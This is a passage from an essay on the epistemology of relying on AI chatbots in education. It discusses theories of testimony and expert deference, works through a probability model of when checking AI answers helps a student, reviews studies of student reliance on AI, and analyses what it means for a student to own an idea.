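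Freiman also denies that the people who wrote the chatbot's training text are the ones testifying, because they never meant to tell the student anything and because treating them as the speakers distracts from the companies that built the system. He proposes a third category, *technology-based belief*.

| Kind of belief | Source | What the source supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument-based | A device | A reading | A gauge shows a half-full tank |
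| Testimony-based | A person | A statement | A shopkeeper says that trade held up |
| Technology-based | A device | A statement | A chatbot's answer includes the same claim |

The new category describes chatbots well, but it doesn't settle when a technology-based belief is justified. It does suggest that a student should check how reliable the system is on questions of this kind, as she would with an instrument, and whether the claim itself stands up to scrutiny, as she would with a speaker. But she can't rely on a chatbot having a conscience or a fear of being caught out, which are part of why people trust shopkeepers and teachers.

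### Whether AI's output is knowledge

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people often mistake the fluent output of language models, the systems behind chatbots, for knowledge. According to the paper, this output lacks reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. Roughly, a historian who blames a war on a treaty shows all three when she monitors her own reasoning, sticks to her claim when someone merely objects loudly, and accepts that she ought to withdraw it if the documents contradict it. The paper holds that language models do none of this, although they are good at finding patterns and developing hypotheses.

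Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion by combining the two common views of justification, that a belief is justified by sufficient reasons and that it is justified by coming from a reliable process. He calls the first kind of justification *reflective*, and it requires understanding the reasons for a claim. Anyone can accept on a mathematician's word that some infinities are larger than others, but only someone who has followed the proof has reflective justification for believing it. Hila argues that language models have no access to the reasons behind their answers and, at best, reliably pass on what people have already worked out.

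AI systems now prove theorems that no person had proved, and separate software can check such proofs line by line, so the claim that these systems only pass on existing knowledge is out of date. It would be strange to deny that mathematicians know such a theorem is true, though Hila could say, perhaps rightly, that nobody has reflective knowledge of it until someone understands its proof.

In any case, a student can gain knowledge from something that has none. A textbook has no beliefs and so no knowledge, yet people learn from textbooks all the time. Hila accepts this, and holds that students get most of their abstract knowledge by trusting a chain of transmission that leads back to people who did the reasoning. The question for Chloe is whether it was rational to trust the chain that ended in her chatbot.

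### Depending on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having any evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He describes his position with a formula, in which A is an expert, B is a layperson and *p* is the claim:

*B has good grounds for thinking that A's belief in p rests on good reasons.*

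Hardwig thinks this is enough to make B's belief rational, even though B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot assess it and might not understand it. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could examine a smaller share of the evidence.

B's reasons show that A knows what she is talking about, but Hardwig denies that they are evidence for *p*. For example, the case against smoking does not get stronger when B hears that doctors have studied it. So a chain of experts who rely on other experts has to end with someone who has the evidence for *p*.

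Hardwig also concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his symptoms and makes his own diagnosis replaces his doctor's judgement with a worse one. He can ask other doctors whether his doctor is any good, but then he is relying on them. Hardwig thinks even a patient who picks the lesser of two experts gets a better opinion than his own.

The formula is harder to apply to Chloe. If language models don't have reasons in the relevant sense, her chatbot can't take the place of A. She could say that A is whoever studied the shops and that the chatbot passed on their findings. But unlike the patient, who knows who his doctor is, Chloe doesn't know who studied the shops or whether anyone did, because a chatbot can produce a claim that nobody has investigated. She could instead treat the chatbot as an instrument with a good record, and then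 she wouldn't need an A. Either way, she needs some evidence that the chatbot is reliable on questions like hers.

### Believing on authority

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that depending on experts is compatible with intellectual autonomy, whereas Hardwig thought that it undermines autonomy. Zagzebski starts from the trust people place in themselves. Nobody can show that their own faculties are reliable without using those faculties, so everyone has to trust them to some degree. Other people have faculties of the same kind, so it would be inconsistent not to trust them at all. Some people will also be better placed to find the truth about a particular subject. Someone who recognises this and adopts those people's beliefs is following her own best judgement about how to reach the truth.

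Zagzebski adapts two principles from Joseph Raz, a philosopher who wrote about political authority:

- **Justification.** Another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what she does than by working it out myself.
- **Pre-emption.** Her belief then *replaces* my other reasons for or against the claim. I don't add it to them.

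Suppose an engineering student calculates that a bridge is safe and an experienced engineer tells her it isn't. If she treats the engineer as an authority in Zagzebski's sense, she sets her own calculation aside. On the rival *total evidence* view, she still gives it some weight, though much less than she gives the engineer's opinion.

Zagzebski says that inanimate objects such as GPS systems can have authority for a person, but that authority between people is stronger because it involves trust. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues against the view that some AI systems have enough authority to pre-empt their users' own reasons. One worry is that users may assume a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. Another is that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, so their mistakes are harder to spot than a human expert's. A third is that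 a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no medical reasons for her belief. This last worry applies less to a chatbot than to a system that labels X-rays, because a chatbot gives reasons on request, although these may not be what produced the answer.

Lange prefers a total evidence view, which he turns into a rule. The user should defer to the AI system unless:

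- the question falls outside the field in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these exceptions applies, Lange's user ends up believing the same thing as a user who lets the AI pre-empt her reasons. But Lange's user still has her own reasons in view, so she can notice when an exception does apply, although this helps little if she never checks for one.

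### The argument for deferring

Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, presents a puzzle about thinking for oneself when experts are available. With AI in place of the experts, it goes like this:

1. A person who wants the answer to a question should form her belief in the most reliable way open to her.
2. On many questions, AI is more reliable than the student.
3. So on those questions, the student should believe AI's answer and not work it out for herself.

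Matheson's examples make the first premise look like common sense. Luna wants to know the molecular formula of caffeine, and a friend who is a chemist tells her. If she tried to work it out from measurements, she would probably make mistakes and end up further from the truth. Similarly, a poor cook who cares only about how the dessert turns out should let a professional make it.

The second premise is clearly true for some questions. AI now does some kinds of expert work better than professionals, let alone students. Lange gives the example of medical scans, which AI can read faster than doctors and in some cases more accurately. But accuracy on scans doesn't show how accurate a chatbot is about the effects of banning cars, and under Lange's first exception, users should not assume that reliability on one kind of question carries over to another.

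The argument also has a gap, because AI may be more reliable than the student without being the most reliable source she has. If a textbook or a teacher is better, the first premise implies that she should consult them. Matheson limits his puzzle to cases in which the novice has the time and ability to find out who the experts are and what they think. In some fields, only experts can identify other experts, so a novice can't rationally defer to them. A student who has no idea when her chatbot is reliable has a similar problem.

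The experts may also disagree, in which case Matheson thinks deferring to them means not believing any particular answer. Anyone who asks AI for an argument instead of an answer risks getting a good argument for one side of a question that experts regard as open.

Still, in many cases AI will be the most reliable source a student has, and she will have good reason to think so. It might seem that she could defer to it and also check its answers to be safe.

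### When checking makes a student less accurate

Whether checking is safe depends on how good she is at it. Suppose a student asks AI a series of questions and checks every answer against her own judgement. When she rejects an answer, she uses her own instead. Four numbers determine how often she ends up right:

- *p*, the probability that AI's answer is right
- *f*, the rate at which she wrongly rejects right answers
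- *d*, the rate at which she catches wrong ones
- *s*, the probability that she is right when she answers alone.

If she accepted everything, her accuracy would be *p*. By checking, she loses some right answers, because she rejects them and then gets the question wrong herself. She also puts some wrong answers right. Her accuracy after checking is therefore

*p* − *pf*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*ds*.

Suppose a student rejects 10% of AI's right answers, catches 30% of its wrong ones and gets 60% of questions right alone. If AI is right 95% of the time, it answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. She rejects 95 of these answers and gets 38 of those questions wrong. She also catches 15 of the 50 wrong answers and corrects 9. She ends up with 29 fewer right answers than if she had accepted everything AI said.

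| AI's accuracy (*p*) | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.921 |
| 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.804 |
| 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.648 |

For this student, checking pays only if AI's accuracy is below about 0.82. Above that, she does better by believing whatever she is told.

Being more suspicious would not help her much when AI is right 95% of the time. Even if she caught every wrong answer, her accuracy would be only 94.2%, lower than if she accepted every answer, because she would still reject too many right ones. If she still caught only 30% of wrong answers, she would have to reject fewer than about 2.4% of right ones for checking to improve her accuracy. The requirement is much easier to meet when AI is only as accurate as she is, because she then only has to reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right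 ones.

The calculation assumes that she is equally likely to be right whether AI's answer was right or wrong. Checking is worth less than the table indicates if the questions AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for her, and more if she has information AI lacks, such as what has happened to the shops in her street.

It also assumes that she falls back on her own judgement when she rejects an AI answer. If she instead looked up those questions in a source that is right 95% of the time, and otherwise checked as before, her accuracy with the better AI system would rise to about 0.96. So the argument is mainly against preferring one's own guesses to a reliable source.

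A student can also reject an answer without putting another in its place. Arnon Keren points out, against Zagzebski, that a person can suspend judgement about a claim as well as believe or disbelieve it. If the invented student leaves every rejected question open, she has 855 right beliefs, 35 wrong ones and 110 open questions out of 1,000. Compared with accepting everything, she avoids 15 errors but gives up 95 right answers. That is worthwhile only if an error is more than six times as bad as a right answer is good. A nurse working out a dose might well think so, but a student doing practice questions probably wouldn't.

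Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgement, and that a person does best to suspend judgement when the authority does. How well this works with a chatbot depends on whether it expresses uncertainty when it should.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Matheson agrees that deferring is usually the best way to get the right answer, but he thinks people can want more than right answers. In one example, Dana, a logic student, is struggling with De Morgan's laws, one of which is that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A, or not B". Her professor tells her that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood, and she believes it. She now has a true and justified belief, and Matheson thinks she has knowledge as well. After more thought, she sees for herself why the two statements are equivalent, and so gains understanding.

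Understanding in this sense means grasping how the reasons support the answer. Matheson holds that a person can pass on a fact just by stating it, but can't pass on understanding that way. A teacher or chatbot can help Dana by giving her examples, but she has to grasp the connection herself.

It also has practical benefits. Matheson describes Bill, who believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine. He then learns that a group of studies was badly flawed. Because he doesn't know what evidence his source relied on, he can't tell whether the news affects his belief. Chloe would have the same problem if a newspaper reported errors in research on town-centre shops, whereas Ben would know whether his essay cited that research.

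Even a failed attempt to understand can be worthwhile. Another of Matheson's characters, Carl, accepts the expert consensus on climate change and tries to follow the evidence, but doesn't know enough statistics to do so. He still learns what the debate is about and which considerations matter, and he may become more realistic about his own limits.

None of this shows that students should trust their own answers over AI's. Matheson opposes only *mere* deference, which is accepting a claim on someone's say-so without looking at the reasons for it. A student can take the answer from a reliable source and then try to see why it is right, or work on the question first and consult the source afterwards. So the argument for deferring gives her a reason to believe AI's answer, but not to stop working on the question.

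Nobody has time to understand everything. In Matheson's example, a sports fan named Stan hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would still lead the National Hockey League in points if he had never scored a goal. Going through decades of match reports to confirm this would waste Stan's time. Checking can also be an insult. If your partner says the dogs have been fed and you demand proof, you are treating your partner as incompetent or dishonest. If chatbots are not testifiers, checking their answers doesn't insult them, so students have one less reason not to check.

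### Practice and independent checkers

In the calculation, the student's ability to check stays the same, but a course is supposed to improve it. Suppose that by the end of her degree she answers 90% of questions correctly alone, rejects only 2% of AI's right answers and catches 60% of its wrong ones. If AI is still right 95% of the time, checking now raises her accuracy to about 97.5%, which is higher than hers or AI's alone.

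She is unlikely to reach that point by accepting every answer. In her first year she loses some marks through clumsy checking, partly because she is still practising, and coursework is a good place to practise because a mistake in an essay doesn't make anyone ill. But practice works best with feedback. A student who never finds out which answers she was wrong to reject might become more confident without getting better at checking.

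Other people may also benefit from her checking. Matheson thinks that if climate scientists agree, one more novice looking into the matter is unlikely to improve what society knows. But he accepts, following Bertrand Russell, that a community gains from members with better intellectual habits.

Hila makes the stronger claim that relying on other people's knowledge works only if people know the reasons for the claims in their own field and monitor the reliability of their sources elsewhere. Commuters crossing a bridge, for example, trust engineers, who trust equations that other people derived. If too many people hand their reasoning to AI, Hila expects errors to spread and future AI systems to have less reliable material to draw on. He does not measure how fast this might happen. His argument gives universities a reason to produce graduates who can check claims in their own subject, but it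 does not show that Chloe in particular should have checked her claim about shops.

The number of checkers matters because one chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer. If ten students check an answer independently and each has a 30% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one catches it is about 97%. Students who all ask the same chatbot whether it is sure are not checking independently, so ten of them may do little better than one. And if each of the ten independent students wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, there is a 65% chance that at least one will reject a given right answer. So the group also needs a way to decide which objections are good, such as a discussion in which people must give reasons.

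### What students do with AI's answers

*Generative AI highlights the contrast between students' dualistic epistemic practices* (Härkki, Thorström and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 student teachers in Finland. In groups of two or three, the students did small research projects with ChatGPT 3.5 and reported how they had used it. Their instructors had repeatedly told them to verify everything ChatGPT produced.

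Most groups copied ChatGPT's answers into their reports without criticising or checking them against independent sources. Only two of the twelve reports explicitly mentioned a need to check. One group observed that the answers looked "quite true" to a novice. Another asked ChatGPT whether its research question was good, and accepted the answer that it was. A third said that it couldn't evaluate an answer because ChatGPT had given no sources. Some groups did check references, and one found that a source didn't exist.

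Härkki and colleagues think that many of the groups treated knowledge as right answers held by an authority. Several groups seemed to believe that validating a claim only meant checking that the cited source contained it, and none described comparing several sources. However, the students were short of time, and Härkki and colleagues acknowledge that low motivation could also explain their behaviour. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old system. Students who behaved the same way with a more accurate one would make fewer errors, but they would not understand more.

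Danish students gave a more reassuring account of themselves in *Authority and inquiry in the age of generative AI* (Jensen, Petersen and Gade, 2026), which collected reports from 28 project groups on a construction management degree. The groups said they mostly used AI for ideas, structure and more professional wording, and kept the analysis and decisions to themselves. Some called it a "fifth member" of the group, but their screenshots mostly show a single question and answer, with no follow-up. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the students did their reasoning in discussions with one another and with their supervisors. They may be right, but the students handed in these reports with their assignments, and one group mentioned that its use of AI counted towards the assessment, so they had good reason to describe themselves as critical.

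Reports of this kind can't show how often students accept wrong answers or reject right ones, because researchers don't know which answers were right. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave undergraduates programming problems and an AI assistant that mixed good suggestions with deliberately wrong ones. They distinguish *overreliance*, which is accepting wrong suggestions (a low *d*), from *underreliance*, which is rejecting helpful ones (a high *f*). Students who overrelied more also tended to trust the assistant more afterwards and to be more satisfied with it. A university that judges an AI tool by how much students like it could therefore choose one that misleads them.

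*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes, found that underreliance was common. In 46 conversations, students ignored correct suggestions and then got the answer wrong on their own. The study takes the small number of students who followed incorrect suggestions as a sign of critical thinking. But that number also depends on how many students received incorrect suggestions, and ignoring correct ones isn't evidence of critical thinking.

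The most frequent outcome, in 66 conversations, was that students followed correct guidance but still got the answer wrong. In another 65, they followed it and got the answer right. The calculation above excludes the first outcome by assuming that anyone who accepts a right answer ends up with one. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice question, but not for guidance that a student has to apply. Those 66 conversations are probably the best evidence here that deferring without understanding can fail even when AI is right.

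Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When AI labelled a case wrongly and gave no explanation, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. When the suggestion came with written reasoning and nothing else, the two groups did not differ significantly. The tutors may still have had an advantage, but this result is a reason not to assume that experts will notice when a well-written explanation is wrong.

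So the tutors were right in about a third of the cases that AI had labelled wrongly. The invented student is right on 18% of the questions AI gets wrong, which makes her a worse checker than the tutors, but not an implausible one.

### Ben and Chloe

Ben relied on other people too, because he checked the chatbot's claim about shops against published sources. Checking it against his own hunch might well have made him less accurate. If the sources were reliable, consulting them probably improved his chances of being right, and it left him able to defend the argument.

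Ben's check was still narrow, much like the kind Härkki and colleagues criticise. He confirmed that the cited sources supported the essay, but AI had chosen those sources. If it had left out every study in which shops lost trade, his essay would have passed the check and still been misleading. He would have learned more from one search for opposing evidence than from rereading another source on the list.

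Chloe's mistake was to defer without good reason to trust the chatbot. Matheson and Lougheed, in *Introduction*, quote a standard proposed by Thomas Scanlon, on which an autonomous person may rely on others' judgement if she can offer independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct. Chloe could have met this standard without opening any sources, for instance if she knew that the system had a good record on factual questions about towns and that researchers largely agreed about the shops. Instead, she believed the argument because she found it convincing. That is a poor reason to think a chatbot reliable, since it could probably have written an equally convincing essay against the ban.

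The teacher's question is also only partly about facts. Matheson and Lougheed point out that nobody minds deferring to an archaeologist about the age of an object, but some philosophers find it troubling to adopt a moral view because someone else holds it. Whether shops lose trade is a factual question, so Chloe could reasonably take the answer from a source she had grounds to trust. But even if a chatbot was never wrong about shops, she would still need to think about the moral question of whether cleaner air is worth the inconvenience to people who need to drive.

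## What it is to own an idea

All four students own their essays about cars, but not all in the same sense. Suppose a local newspaper prints the essays and a shopkeeper writes in to complain. Ben could answer the complaint properly. Dan would be the right person to ask about his essay, but he couldn't give a useful answer.

### Four senses of owning

A person deserves *credit* for an idea when they did the work of producing or improving it. They can deserve this credit even if the idea is false, unlike the credit for being right that some philosophers use to define knowledge. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a paper on AI tools for changing habits, cites research by He and colleagues, who found that people's judgements of credit depended on the type and amount of a contribution and on who took the initiative.

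*Answerability* means being able to give reasons for a claim and being properly expected to give them. *Felt ownership*, which psychologists call psychological ownership, is the sense that something is "mine", regardless of legal ownership. *Formal authorship* is a status that a school, journal or legal system grants under its rules.

| | Credit for the argument | Able to answer for it | Feels it is theirs | Named author |
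|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No, only for checking it | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | No | No | No | Yes |

Dan has only formal authorship, though the school can rightly expect answers from him that he can't give. Small changes to the story separate the other three senses. If Ana's essay turned up unsigned in thirty years, after she had forgotten writing it, she would still deserve credit for an argument she could no longer defend or recognise. If a classmate had handed in the essay Ben checked, Ben could still defend it, though he neither thought of the argument nor signed it. And Chloe could feel that an anonymous leaflet says exactly what she has always thought, without having written or tested any of it.

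### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

Before ChatGPT existed, people were already putting their names to AI-written text that they did not regard as their own. In July 2022, Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine visiting New York and post four postcards on a website (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023). Participants wrote one card themselves and used text from GPT-3, an early language model, for the other three. They edited up to 30 words of one, chose another from a set of three and were given the last.

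Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people who each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI". Answers for the three AI-written cards leaned towards the AI, and being able to edit or choose made no significant difference. Yet on each of those cards, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field. The researchers call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

In a second study, 96 people each received two finished postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they picked the authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 named the AI while 79 named Sasha. The two studies differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that people's willingness to credit an AI depends heavily on whether the form lists it as an option.

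A postcard is a low-stakes test of whether people credit AI, because readers mainly use the name at the bottom to see who is sending greetings. One participant compared using AI to using Word, which nobody thinks of crediting. But a teacher normally takes the name on a school essay to show whose thinking she is marking, so leaving AI uncredited there is more misleading.

### What makes a text feel like one's own

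More recent experiments also find that people feel less ownership of work they did with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 55 computing students three short programming problems. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use Google with its AI features switched off. The students were asked how much of the code they submitted was their own, a question adapted from an essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues. The ChatGPT group said 45% on average and the Google group 81%. On a four-question scale of felt ownership from 1 to 5, the ChatGPT group averaged 2.9 and the Google group 4.3.

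The first of these measures is closer to an estimate of who typed what than to a feeling. Answers in the ChatGPT group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the average describes few of its members. The loss extended beyond feeling to memory. Immediately afterwards, 22 of the 26 students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 14 of the 29 with ChatGPT. It is hard to take responsibility for code you can't remember, though remembering a line doesn't prove that you understand it.

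*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) suggests that felt ownership doesn't simply follow the share of the work a person has done, so teachers can't use it as a rough guide to credit. In the experiment, 176 people recruited online wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with an AI that suggested sentences on request, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. On a seven-point scale, felt ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Because each task came with only one kind of help, some of that difference may reflect how people feel about the different kinds of document.

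The comparison between participants is cleaner. Half of them, chosen at random, received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own earlier writing. They felt 0.43 points more ownership than the rest, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. An assistant that sounds like the student can therefore make her feel more ownership of an essay even when she wrote less of it.

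*AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which another kind of personalisation had the opposite effect. The 46 participants read two opposing articles and then wrote an argumentative essay. For one group, the AI based its suggestions only on passages the participant had highlighted, and for the other it used the full articles. The first group highlighted more but edited less, and felt less autonomy and ownership. Qin and colleagues think highlighting had become a way to give the AI material rather than to make sense of the articles. So matching a writer's voice and selecting her material seem to affect her differently.

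Effort also affects how much people feel they own a text, even when it hardly affects the content. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) had 29 people write prompts from which an AI generated short stories. To submit a short prompt, participants had to hold down a button for up to a minute in one condition and push a slider up and down as many as 225 times in another. Median felt ownership was 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button, 41 with the held button and 47.5 with the slider.

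The prompts also got longer, so people did put more into their stories. But felt ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.5) than with the number of words (0.28). One participant felt closer to the story because moving the slider "felt like work", even though moving it added nothing to the plot. Participants always used the ordinary button first, however, so practice may explain part of the increase.

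People mean different things by "ownership" of an idea. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write eight short paragraphs, each under different conditions, and to rate one statement about "personal ownership" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.71 with no AI and 2.00 with an ordinary chatbot. It was 4.25 with a chatbot that would only ask questions, and 3.00 with one whose answers stayed blurred unless the user held down four keys at once.

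In interviews, 17 of the 24 said that ownership depended on how much of the work was theirs and how little they had relied on AI, 14 said it depended on whose ideas they were, and 12 mentioned wording or structure. Some meant something close to being able to answer for the text. One said that a text was their own if they would "know exactly what answer to give" when quizzed on it. A single rating can't separate these meanings, and longer questionnaires don't necessarily separate them either. The one that Joshi and Vogel used, like the one in the experiment with Emma, averages a question about responsibility with questions about personal and emotional connection.

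Even so, some of the results fit what a teacher might hope. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas on their own before turning to an AI, as Ana did, felt more ownership than people who used it from the start. Students interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) were consistently unwilling to hand over interpretation and voice, and one said they would be "ashamed" to call themselves a writer if they let AI write for them. But people may not mind losing the feeling of ownership. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on AI found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without it, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

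### Reasons one could defend among equals

Catherine Elgin, the philosopher whose demanding description of epistemic agents educational researchers have borrowed, puts answerability at the centre of responsible thinking. In *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), she treats people who know things as agents and not onlookers, who accept positions partly for the further progress those positions make possible. Larson, in *Responsibility to Reflect*, sets out the principle behind her view of responsibility. It adapts Immanuel Kant's test for moral principles, and Elgin reaches it in three steps:

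1. **Accept a consideration only if everyone could accept it.** This rules out little by itself, because a person who finds a reason convincing tends to assume that others will too.
2. **Find out whether it looks acceptable to one's peers.** This corrects the first problem but creates another, since a consideration can be popular without being right.
3. **Use only what one could endorse as a member of a group that makes its own rules.** The members of such a group have to persuade one another with reasons, so winning a vote is not enough.

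Larson calls the result the Epistemic Imperative. People should reason only with beliefs and principles they "could advocate and endorse in a community of epistemic equals".

Larson illustrates this with Theodore, who has read a book about Clifford the Big Red Dog and so believes that dogs can grow to over 20 feet tall. His reason does not hold up when his friends ask how he came to believe this. Theodore did have a reason, just as Chloe has one when she says that the essay convinced her. Elgin asks whether the reason would still count as one after other competent people had examined it.

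Some people can give no reason for what they believe. Elgin calls such beliefs *heteronomous*, meaning roughly that they come from a person's surroundings and not from the person's own reflection. Larson's main example is someone who grew up in a religion and draws moral conclusions from one of its doctrines, but cannot say why anyone should accept the doctrine. He holds that a scientific belief can be heteronomous in the same way, so a belief is not a person's own just because it is true. Elgin also separates belief from *acceptance*, which is active and always involves reflection and assessment, according to New Books Network's summary of her view. Chloe plainly believes that the town should ban cars, but it is much less clear whether she accepts it in Elgin's sense.

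One worry is that the community might be wrong or unfair. Lee's poorly supported answer, for example, went onto the poster of Jessie's group although most members rejected it. Elgin can reply that this group was not behaving as a community of equals, because the third step requires reasons. It is harder to say who the equals are, since an argument that satisfies a class of twelve-year-olds may not convince economists. This may help teaching, because the standard can rise as students learn more, but it also means that a student can meet Elgin's standard while being badly mistaken.

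In *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, Gunn and Lynch define agency as the "capacity to take responsibility for our own epistemically relevant mental states" and for our wider contributions to the epistemic environment, the surroundings in which people come to know things. The second part of the definition covers Dan. He has no belief about cars to take responsibility for, but if the newspaper prints his essay, he has published a claim that other people may rely on.

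Their definition treats epistemic agency as a capacity, so Dan can have it without using it, much as he does on Simion's account. Gunn and Lynch argue that the same uses of the internet can undermine people's agency in some ways and increase it in others. The same seems true of chatbots. Ben used one to get an argument and a list of sources in seconds, which left him more time to check them, while Dan treated it as a reason not to read anything.

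### Whether answerability is enough

A bold version of these ideas is that a student owns an idea if she can answer for it, wherever it came from. This thesis is attractive partly because nobody can trace the origins of most of what they think. If ownership required originality, a chemistry teacher would own almost none of the chemistry she teaches. The thesis also fits what other people usually need from the owner of a claim. The shopkeeper wants someone who can explain the claim about trade and correct it if it is wrong, and he has no reason to care who thought of it first. Finally, the thesis gives a student who has used AI something useful to do, since she can still make the argument hers by learning to defend it.

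Plagiarism is the natural counterexample to the view that owning an idea means being able to answer for it. Suppose Ben had copied his argument from Ana's notebook and could explain every step. Ana would still deserve the credit, and he would have wronged her by taking it. Copying from a chatbot usually has no obvious victim, though the chatbot may be repeating somebody's argument without naming them. In either case, Ben would mislead his teacher if she had asked for the students' own arguments.

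Defenders of the thesis should concede that being answerable for an idea does not earn a person credit for it. They can still say that answerability is enough for a different kind of ownership, in which the idea becomes part of what the person thinks and is prepared to act on. A surgeon who uses a technique someone else invented owns her decision to use it, and a patient can rightly ask her to justify that decision.

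Another difficulty is that a good lawyer can defend a claim she thinks is false. She can give reasons for it and answer objections, but the claim is her client's. Ownership therefore requires commitment as well as skill. A person who owns a claim changes her mind if her defence of it collapses, while a lawyer can lose the case without changing hers.

The thesis may also be too demanding. A farmer can see that a cow is ill without being able to explain how, and a shy student or one working in a second language may understand an argument and still defend it badly in front of a class. If answering means speaking fluently under pressure, the thesis implies that these people don't own ideas that are plainly theirs. It is more plausible if they can answer in other ways, such as by pointing to the cow's gait or writing a reply overnight.

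With these changes, answerability is enough to make an idea one's own position. A person has to be able to support the claim in some suitable way and be ready to give it up if the support fails. Where the idea came from doesn't affect this kind of ownership, though it matters for credit and for honesty towards the teacher.

### A proof and a memorised defence

Suppose a student uses a textbook to learn Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so at least one prime is not on the list.

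The student invented none of this. Now a classmate objects that the new number need not be prime. She agrees, and gives an example:

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509.

She points out that 59 and 509 are both missing from the list, which is all the proof needs. Someone else asks whether adding 2 instead of 1 would work. She tries it with the list 2 and 3 and gets 8, whose only prime factor, 2, is already on the list. She can see which step fails, because dividing 8 by 2 leaves no remainder. She can defend the proof as well as anyone, although the credit for it belongs to Euclid.

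Another student has AI write out the proof with replies to the most likely objections, and memorizes the whole sheet. She gives the same reply about 30,031, because it was on the sheet. The sheet doesn't cover the question about adding 2, so she either says nothing or recites the reply to a different question. If the sheet contained a mistake, she would defend that too. She can't work out a new answer from the reasons, so she doesn't own the proof the way the first student does.

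A longer sheet would have covered adding 2, and a very long one might get her through any oral exam a teacher has time to give. Answering unexpected questions is therefore good evidence of answerability, but a student can do it without being answerable for the idea. Memorising can also be a step towards understanding, and she may see the point of the proof a week later.

Swapping the two students' sources would make no difference. A student can learn a textbook proof by rote, or work through an AI's proof until she can answer either objection. But students can now get a defence to memorise more easily. Textbooks rarely print replies to objections against a particular student's essay, whereas a chatbot will write them in a minute. A teacher who wanted to know whether Chloe had memorised a prepared defence could ask about a town where most shoppers drive in from surrounding villages. To answer,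 Chloe would have to work out whether the case for the ban still holds there, which requires more than knowing what her essay says.

### What authorship rules settle

Formal rules have to work without anyone examining the author in this way. Medical journals commonly follow the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. As Draxler and colleagues summarise them, an author must have contributed significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, drafted or critically revised it, and approved the final version, and must take responsibility for all of it. When a few researchers began listing AI systems as co-authors, *Nature* and the preprint server arXiv adopted policies against it and recommended describing the tool's use in the methods section. Bergh and colleagues include such a disclosure in their own paper, listing the AI tools they used and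 stating that they "retain full responsibility for ideas, interpretations, and claims".

Many universities have also replaced early bans with policies that allow students to use AI if they disclose it. Copyright law varies between countries. The US Copyright Office protects only what a human created, and concluded in 2025 that, with current technology, writing prompts alone does not make someone the author of the result.

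These rules mainly determine whom to blame, whom to contact and who can stop others from copying the text. The journal criteria require a real intellectual contribution, but an editor normally has to take the authors' word for it. Someone who signs a paper without understanding it is just as accountable for its errors as someone who understands every line, and Dan is accountable for his unread essay in the same way.

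Copyright is even less connected to knowledge, because it protects the way a text expresses ideas and not the ideas themselves. Under the American approach, Ana could hold copyright in the sentences of hers that remain after the AI's polishing, even if their claims about the shops are false. If Ben kept the chatbot's wording, he might hold no copyright in the essay, even if he could defend every line.

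### Who answers, according to researchers

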